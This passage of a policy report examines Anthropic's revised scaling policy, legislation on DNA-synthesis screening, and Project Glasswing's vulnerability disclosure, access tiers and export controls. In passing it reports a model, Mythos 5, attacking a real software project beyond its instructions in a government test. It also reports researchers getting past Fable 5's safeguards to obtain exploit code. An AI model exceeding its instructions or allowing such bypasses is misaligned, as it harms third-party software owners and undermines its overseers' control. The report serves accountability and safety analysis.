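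Events have since given this argument some support. In November, under the new policy, Anthropic declared that AI was doubling the speed of progress. The old policy would have required the company to have protections in place that it thought it could not build in time. But the declaration was in a filing to investors, where leaving out something important carries legal risk, so securities law may partly explain why Anthropic made it.

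### The case against the change, and some replies

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A Risk Report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will probably attract less. They are less worried than other critics because they never thought a pause was likely and the promise already had an exception. Their point about what Anthropic would have done is fair, but it does not help people who relied on what Anthropic seemed to promise.

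Some of those people feel misled. A critic of the rewrite, commenting on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that almost every Anthropic employee he spoke to described the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, raises the question of whether Anthropic benefited from how people reacted to promises it later abandoned. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, but he concedes that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. But a promise is useful to others mainly because it is hard to withdraw, and this matters even more for conditional promises, which work only if competitors believe them.

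Another objection is that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much. For instance, it could have set a minimum level of staffing for safety work or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The collective-action argument doesn't rule these out, and Anthropic's defenders have not given a good reason for omitting them.

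Williams and Freund also criticize Anthropic for largely evaluating its own work, though this has improved somewhat. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve outside reviewers and can request a review itself, and METR has published one review. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that information had been removed. The company also used to promise fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

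Anthropic's conduct complicates its argument that acting alone is pointless. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei did not make the delay conditional on his competitors, and the policy did not require him to. If Anthropic can delay training by six weeks, it could perhaps have promised a pause of limited length in advance. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished.

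The collective-action argument is also in tension with Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, partly because they lose recruits to it when they don't. If that effect is as strong as he believes, Alder's restraint influences Birch, and acting alone achieves more than the table of payoffs suggests. The two views are consistent only if competitors copy undemanding practices but not demanding ones such as long pauses. That may well be true, but it limits how much what he calls the "race to the top" can achieve.

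Williams and Freund wrote in March that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and it has since done so. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he has proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast companies use AI to build better AI. According to Tech Trenches, the law would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, whereas Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI company supported his earlier call for a voluntary slowdown. Their support does not oblige them to slow down.

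Under a law, neither Alder nor Birch could gain by going ahead alone, and neither would have to trust the other. The law would not bind developers in China, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up only part of that lead. But if every new model had to wait, the combined delays could exceed the lead within a few generations.

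## Screening of DNA orders as a protection against AI-assisted bioweapons

If one developer's model refuses to help with a biological weapon, the person asking can try a competitor's. Screening of DNA orders works whichever model the person used. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending the sequence as a text file to a company that makes it. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might order its genetic material the same way, and the company can refuse to make it.

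Scientists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002 and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2017, before today's AI existed. Stewart writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the main barrier this century has been expertise, which AI may now supply. How much it helps is still uncertain. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of a 2025 laboratory trial in which language models frequently gave novices incorrect advice. Those models are more than a year old, though, and it would be rash to assume that newer ones make the same mistakes.

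### What suppliers check

Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, describes two checks in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match is called a sequence of concern. If there is one, the supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and what the order is for, and then decides whether to make the DNA.

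The second check is necessary because many people who order such sequences are developing vaccines or tests. It is less exact than the first, and Gammack says that deciding whether a customer has a good reason can come down to subjective judgement. He wants standards that an auditor could apply. The first check produces many false alarms that staff have to review.

### How AI developers rely on the checks

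AI developers don't screen DNA orders and often have no dealings with the companies that do, but they still rely on screening to some extent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (its May 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks) included a test of whether the model could design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' screening. The test makes sense only if Anthropic sees screening as one of the obstacles between its users and a weapon. But it measured only how far the model could weaken screening, and a good result offers little reassurance if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen. A developer that relies on screening should publish two estimates of the risk, one with screening and one without, so that readers can see how much of the safety comes from companies it doesn't control.

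In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies came closer to acknowledging their dependence on DNA suppliers' screening when they signed an open letter asking legislators to make it compulsory. They did not say what their companies would do if legislators refused or if a supplier missed a dangerous order.

### From a voluntary protocol to a condition of funding

DNA suppliers began screening orders without being legally required to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations wrote screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. In 2009 suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers, but companies that do not join have made no such commitment. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

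California's legislature tried to change this in 2021 by passing a bill that would have required suppliers either to join the consortium or to have the state's health department verify that their screening was at least as strong as the consortium's. The governor vetoed the bill that October, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB70*.

The federal government instead set conditions on its research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, describes a framework the White House issued on April 29, 2024. The framework required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. Suppliers confirmed their own compliance and could choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health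 Security.

The first requirements of the US framework for screening DNA orders took effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days (quoted in Rutgers University's guidance to researchers). The deadline passed that August with no replacement. A stricter stage of the old framework was due on October 13, 2026, when suppliers were supposed to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

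The replacement, a policy called NSTM-6, came on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences money may buy only from certified suppliers. To be eligible, a supplier must screen every order above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, verify customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to check whether the screening works, which is a large improvement on relying on suppliers' assurances.

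The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. They may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with a limited exception for offline use.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Under that law, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a laboratory employee could start a case even if no official had noticed a violation.

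A privately funded laboratory can ignore the policy. NTI adds that a later president could rewrite it, and that NIST has to carry out its part only if it has the funding.

### California's AB 1864 and the bills in Congress

California now has a law that covers private buyers. The governor signed AB 1864 on September 30, 2026, and under the state's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the text, which forbids companies to make synthetic DNA in California, or sell it to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and post a public statement that they do. Makers of benchtop machines have the same duties. The law makes the framework's recommendations mandatory for California suppliers.

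The legislature tied the law to the September 2024 version of the framework, so later versions don't apply unless the legislature amends the law. Five weeks after the signing, the White House replaced that version. A supplier with both Californian and federally funded customers may therefore have to meet two standards. Freezing the rule protects California from a weaker federal policy, but it also prevents the state from automatically adopting a better one.

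The maximum penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a full year, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The state Justice Department estimates that enforcement will cost $2.3 million a year from mid-2027, partly because it will need an expert to tell when a supplier has broken the law, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

The law may matter more in a private lawsuit. California courts generally presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and thereby caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The legislature wrote that it wanted to protect residents from biohazards and that suppliers "must take due care". A victim of an attack could probably use that presumption against a supplier that shipped the material without screening. The supplier would also struggle to argue that the attacker's crime was too remote to be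 its responsibility, because screening is meant to prevent criminal misuse.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

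| Rule | Whom it covers | Who checks compliance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consortium protocol (2009)** | Suppliers that choose to join | The industry itself | In use, voluntary |
| **Federal framework (2024)** | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers | Suppliers vouch for themselves | Replaced on November 5, but still the standard in California's law |
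| **NSTM-6 (2026)** | The same buyers and their suppliers | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| **California's AB 1864 (2026)** | Anyone making synthetic DNA in California or selling it there | Suppliers vouch for themselves; the Attorney General can sue | Signed, in effect from January 1, 2027 |
| **S. 3741** | Every supplier selling to US customers | Auditors and testers | Not law |

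The consortium's protocol is little more than a promise, the two federal policies are conditions of funding, and AB 1864 is a statutory duty. California has also postponed the framework's stricter stage until October 13, 2027, so neither NSTM-6 nor AB 1864 will apply in full for most of 2027.

### The open letter of June 2026

The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), two American think tanks, organised the letter and published it on June 3, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories ask legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. They also want suppliers to record what they make, so that investigators can trace threats that get past screening. They urge Congress to act in the current session and suggest that states consider their own rules based on existing federal and industry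 guidelines, which California did within four months.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has an unusually broad group of signatories. They include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. So did Gammack, the head of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, and the chair of the consortium's board. Sayash Kapoor, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, also signed. His signature is consistent with that criticism, because the letter concedes that the evidence on AI's current contribution to biological threats is mixed and also bases its case for screening on older dangers.

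The AI executives have a good public-spirited reason to want this law. A developer's safeguards cover only its own models, and Stewart reports that only 3% of biological design tools (AI systems that predict or design biological sequences) had safety measures in 2025. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 13 such tools high-risk, and eight of those were open source, meaning anyone can run and modify them. Nobody can reliably add refusals to a program people have already downloaded, but a DNA supplier can still turn down a user's order.

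AI companies also have a selfish reason to support screening. It costs them almost nothing, and no developer loses users to a competitor when a DNA company turns a customer away. Screening might also ease the pressure for stricter filters on AI models, which sometimes hinder legitimate biologists. The signatories don't mention this self-interest, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Whether this shifts the burden

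A DNA supplier could fairly complain that AI companies are making an old risk worse and asking a smaller industry to deal with it. Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means giving up a sale. He also expects conventional screening to become less effective because AI helps scientists design sequences that look less like natural ones. Suppliers will then need better software, partly because of the AI companies' products, and the companies did not offer in the letter to pay for any of this.

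The reply is that suppliers control whether the DNA is made. A developer can refuse to answer a question but never sees the order, while the supplier reads the sequence before making the DNA and can decline to make it. The supplier also contributes to the danger more directly than many third parties do, because it makes the material and is paid for it. The software maintainer whom AISI's test put at risk had only maintained software. Only knowledge is divided between developer and supplier, because the developer may see someone asking alarming questions while the supplier sees an ordinary-looking order, and neither usually sees what the other sees.

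Many suppliers don't regard a duty to screen as a burden, provided that it covers everyone. A company that skips screening can win an order that a careful one delays or refuses, so a universal rule would remove a disadvantage that careful companies now accept voluntarily. It would also benefit them commercially, because a rule they already meet raises costs mainly for their competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, among the risks for policymakers.

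The reply is convincing about who should do the screening, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. Developers could reasonably help pay for better screening software and NIST's testing, especially because NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

### How well screening works and how much it covers

The best-known test of screening software is a 2025 study in *Science* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The researchers, from Microsoft and several organisations that make or use screening software, used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. The existing software did not detect the variants reliably. After updates, it flagged on average about 97% of the variants the researchers thought most likely to still work.

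This is encouraging because it shows that suppliers can fix at least some weaknesses quickly once someone finds them. But the researchers never made the proteins, so the 97% depends on their computer predictions of which variants would be dangerous. The figure also measures only the software's performance, and a supplier with excellent software can still ship a flagged order because a busy employee accepted the customer's explanation.

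Real suppliers did much worse in a 2023 test. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers were trying to expose weaknesses, so an ordinary criminal might well have less success, and the test came before the 2024 framework. Still, it suggests that screening software's performance in a study can be a poor guide to what suppliers will catch.

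Less is known about coverage. The consortium, an industry group, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Stewart says that a majority of suppliers belong to it. A share of suppliers can differ from a share of capacity, because a few large firms can dominate a market that also contains many small ones.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, hopes to achieve by 2030. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio presumably thought the industry had not yet reached these targets when it set them.

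### A worked example of partial coverage

Suppose, using invented numbers, people make 10,000 attempts to get help from AI models and then order dangerous DNA. The models' safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, which leaves 500. Screening stops 95% of the dangerous orders placed with firms that screen, but those firms have only 80% of the market.

| Situation | Attempts that get past the models | Orders that screening stops | Orders that get through | Share of all attempts |
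|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose suppliers at random | 500 | 380 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Attackers seek out firms that don't screen | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| Every firm screens | 500 | 475 | 25 | 0.25% |

If attackers choose a DNA supplier at random, the share of attempts that get through is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *c* × *s*), where *m* is the share of attempts that the models' safeguards stop, *c* is the share of the market that screens orders and *s* is the share of screened orders that screening stops. With *m* = 0.95, *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.95, this is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.012, or 1.2% of attempts.

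Of the 120 orders that get through in the first case, 100 go to firms that don't screen, so perfect software at the other firms would still let those 100 through. Extending the existing software to 90% of the market would cut the total to about 73.

An attacker who looks for a firm that doesn't screen needs to find only one, however small, so screening by 80% of the market can give much less protection than it seems to. Sentinel Bio accounts for this in its targets, which also include policies and disclosures that leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. If that worked, determined attackers would be closer to choosing a supplier at random.

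The example is probably too optimistic about universal screening, because it assumes that people who get past a model's safeguards are no better than anyone else at getting past a supplier's checks, when they may well be more skilled. If screening stopped only 60% of their orders, 2% of all attempts would get through instead of 0.25%. But an attacker who obtains the DNA still has to do difficult laboratory work, so none of these percentages is the chance of a successful attack.

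The example also gives some support to the worry about shifting the burden. If Congress made screening universal and developers responded by relaxing their safeguards, so that they stopped only 75% of attempts instead of 95%, then 1.25% would get through, about the same as under partial coverage with random choice. The public would have gained nothing, and suppliers would be doing work that developers used to do. A screening law would therefore be safer alongside a rule that prevents developers from relaxing their safeguards because of it.

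### What a binding rule adds, and what it needs audits for

A binding rule would mainly make it illegal not to screen orders. This would move the example from the second row towards the third, which is a twentyfold reduction. It would also give someone the power to act before an attack, whereas the consortium has no authority over non-members.

But a law that requires every firm to say it screens orders doesn't ensure that they all do. Suppose that the law covers the whole market, and that firms with 10% of it post the required statement but don't screen. If attackers choose firms at random, about 0.7% of attempts get through. If they learn which firms don't screen, 5% get through, the same as without the law. Gammack argues that a regulation without audits or consequences is in effect a voluntary guideline.

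California's law is exposed to this problem because it relies on suppliers' own statements and does not provide for inspections or test orders, although it does cover private buyers. NSTM-6 provides for proper testing but leaves out private buyers. S. 3741 would cover private buyers and provide for testing. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill, describes it as covering every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial testing.

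The public statements that AB 1864 requires could still be useful in court, because the Attorney General could probably also sue a supplier for deception if it posted a false one, as in the case against OpenAI. However, a public list of firms that have made the statement may help attackers work out which firms have not. Public accountability therefore conflicts with the uncertainty that Sentinel Bio wants to preserve. Confidential audits would avoid most of this conflict, because a regulator could learn which suppliers fail without naming them publicly.

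Audits cannot cover a supplier that sells from one foreign country to a buyer in another. Hopkins thinks conditions on access to the US market may lead foreign suppliers to screen anyway, since few would want to give up American customers, and also points to parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The market conditions should work on large exporters but are less likely to work on a small firm that has never had an American customer, which is the kind of firm an attacker would look for.

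Even a well-audited system leaves a gap in responsibility. A certified supplier could use verified software, check the customer properly and still ship a dangerous sequence that the software missed. It would have complied with NSTM-6, so it would owe no penalty, and it could argue in a negligence case that it did everything the government asked. The developer whose model helped the attacker would have had no duty to screen DNA, so the victims might have nobody to sue except the attacker.

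## Project Glasswing and the software owners who must make the repairs

A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order, but someone who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to order anything. The main protection is for software owners to repair flaws in their software before attackers find them, and by early 2026 AI had made flaws much easier to find.

Anthropic judged that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, it announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before models with similar abilities spread.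 In June, it added about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

Project Glasswing depends on partners to guard a model that runs with reduced safeguards, and on software owners to write, release and install repairs. Each new partner can find and repair more flaws but is also another place from which the model could leak.

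### One flaw, from discovery to installed repair

wolfSSL is a library, meaning ready-made code that other programs include, and billions of devices use it to secure their connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. wolfSSL has since released a repair. The table shows the steps such a flaw goes through.

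| Step | Who controls it | Who can delay it | Who bears the harm of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Find the flaw** | Anthropic, which chooses what to scan | Anthropic | Users, if an attacker finds the flaw first |
| **Check that it is real** | Usually one of six security firms that Anthropic has engaged | The firm, or Anthropic if it engages too few | Users, and owners who could have started work sooner |
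| **Report it to the owner** | Anthropic and the firms | Anthropic, or an owner who asks for fewer reports | Users, who still know nothing of the flaw |
| **Write and release a repair** | The owner, here wolfSSL | The owner | Users and every company that builds on the code |
| **Put the repair into products** | Each manufacturer that uses the library | The manufacturer, which may have stopped supporting old devices | People who own those devices |
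| **Install it** | The device's owner, or the manufacturer through automatic updates | Either of them | The device's owner and anyone whose data it handles |

A bank customer whose device contains an old copy of wolfSSL probably doesn't know the library is there, and she controls at most the last step. A delay at any of the other five steps could cost her money.

wolfSSL is a fairly easy case because a company sells licences and support for it, so it has paid staff. FatFs, a library for reading storage devices that is built into security cameras, drones and industrial controllers, is much harder. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that a security company disclosed seven flaws in FatFs and that its maintainer does not respond. Every manufacturer therefore has to write its own repair.

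### Whether repair kept pace with discovery

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded an early version of these totals, which allows a comparison over about five months.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 (Mythos Preview only) | 37,966 (all Claude models) |
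| Flaws reported to owners | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Software projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that owners had repaired doubled, but the number waiting for repair tripled. Owners received about 3,500 new reports in this period and made about 530 repairs, or more than six reports for each repair. At that rate of repair, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. A flaw counts as repaired once the owner releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

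In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Most owners were still within the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw, some repairs went uncounted because owners didn't announce them, and the people who repair software were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because even if all 629 repairs had been to flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those reports would still have been open in November.

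Some reports need no repair, though. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to owners without an independent check, in some cases at the owners' request. The security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the owner is unlikely to fix. Garrity (2026) recalls in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Mythos reported five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw.

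Garrity also found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the software's owner, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the owners rated 51.3% that way. His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws and so competes for attention with Anthropic's lists, but the lower ratings came from the owners, who know best how people use their code. Garrity also found that Anthropic's totals did not match its detailed record. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November because many reported findings were duplicates.

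If half of the reports needed no repair, owners would have repaired about 25% of the real flaws rather than 12%. Even at that rate, repair fell well behind discovery in open-source software.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details of its findings and expects people to trust it. Anthropic partly answers this objection by publishing a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details, but only after it releases them, and the hash doesn't prove that a flaw was serious.

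Companies with paid staff seem to have done much better than volunteers at repairing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic security product used a weaker model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but the May update gives no total for how many they repaired.

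Volunteers are only one cause of the backlog. By November the security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached owners after confirmation. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says that it and the firms have not reported many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity. According to Garrity, owners had repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them.

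### Shorter deadlines for owners

From January 1, 2027, owners will have less time to repair flaws before Anthropic publishes them. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after Anthropic reports them and all others after 45 days, or when a repair is released if that comes first. An owner who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

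The argument for shorter disclosure deadlines is that secrecy protects users less than it used to, because if Claude can find a flaw, an attacker's model may soon find it too. Users who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature, and publication may be the only practical way to warn the manufacturers who use a library like FatFs. The argument against is that publishing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look, and the owner may be a volunteer with 40 other reports to read.

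Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that owners had repaired, and most flaws were still open, so 30 days may not be as generous as the average makes it seem. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace. This promise matters more than the deadlines, because each deadline starts only when a report arrives. However, the promise is voluntary.

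### Guarding the model

Unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the project. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private chat group had been using the model ever since, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of effects on its core systems.

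The vendor worked for Anthropic, so restricted access depends on organisations beyond the listed Glasswing partners, and this incident is not evidence that those partners were careless. David Lindner, the security chief of another company, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the partners and that a leak was nearly inevitable.

A simple calculation supports him. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% for 50 organisations and about 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the number of partners even if each is careful.

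### What binds the partners

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Whom it is for | Maximum users | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | No default limit | Identity checks, secure logins and frequent replacement of access keys |
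| **Red Team Access** | Professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission to test them | 75 | Also background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and evidence of a genuine testing team |
| **Specialized Access** (includes Glasswing members) | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | Also managed devices with malware protection, and a review of each applicant together with the US government |

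These are conditions of access, and applicants also accept contract terms. For many of the security controls, an applicant only has to attest that it has them, much as DNA suppliers in California vouch for their own screening. Anthropic's software enforces some other conditions. For example, an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform that exceeds its user limit loses the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. As with the practices for evaluators, outsiders whose systems a partner damages cannot enforce these terms.

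The terms mostly address people who might misuse the model. They are less suited to a model that exceeds its instructions, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real software project in AISI's test. On August 31 Anthropic said it was developing practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, to accompany those for evaluators. Its public description of the October terms mentions no requirement that partners list permitted targets in every prompt or watch the model in real time. A partner could therefore vet all its staff and still let the model attack a third party's software.

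An early rule obstructed repairs by requiring partners to keep their findings inside the programme. The rule existed partly because partners feared that publicity would make them targets. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed it in May, under pressure from lawmakers and others who thought it put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Partners may now share findings with open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards.

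### Letting customers review their own alerts

Anthropic needs records of what customers do, because an attacker can split an operation across many sessions and accounts. It therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and strong safeguards for general use. Banks and other regulated companies objected. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* dates Anthropic's response to September 1.

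Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes that response, a system that lets customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's automated monitoring searches the records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen passwords. It sends any alert to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to look at it.

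This makes detection dependent on the customer. It should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief and knows its own staff's habits. It works less well if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, or if its security team is too busy to read the alerts. Anthropic's post does not mention any duty for customers to investigate alerts or report back. Anthropic could sensibly require customers to report confirmed misuse, without making them hand over the underlying data.

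The system was not yet generally available in October. Until it is, organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can use the models with reduced safeguards for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic presumably trusts these organisations, but the exemption removes its best way of noticing if that trust was misplaced.

OpenAI takes a similar approach. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), by June it was already vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its more capable models for cyber defence, while Anthropic was still working on a formal programme. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* adds that OpenAI introduced a comparable data policy in August. Both companies therefore decide which defenders get the best tools, and rejected applicants cannot appeal to an outside body.

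### The export controls of June 2026

The US government overrode Anthropic's access decisions three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on June 12 barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

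Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business is a Glasswing partner. The researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some of its own older ones, and says all of them could write the same demonstration. It argues that if every developer had to recall models over such narrow weaknesses, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

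The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the most likely basis was a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

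On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. For a few days, the government decided which defenders could use the model. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

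The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to important new models and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. *Policy Pulse* reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. These commitments have more force than an ordinary voluntary promise because the government could punish a breach without first going to court.

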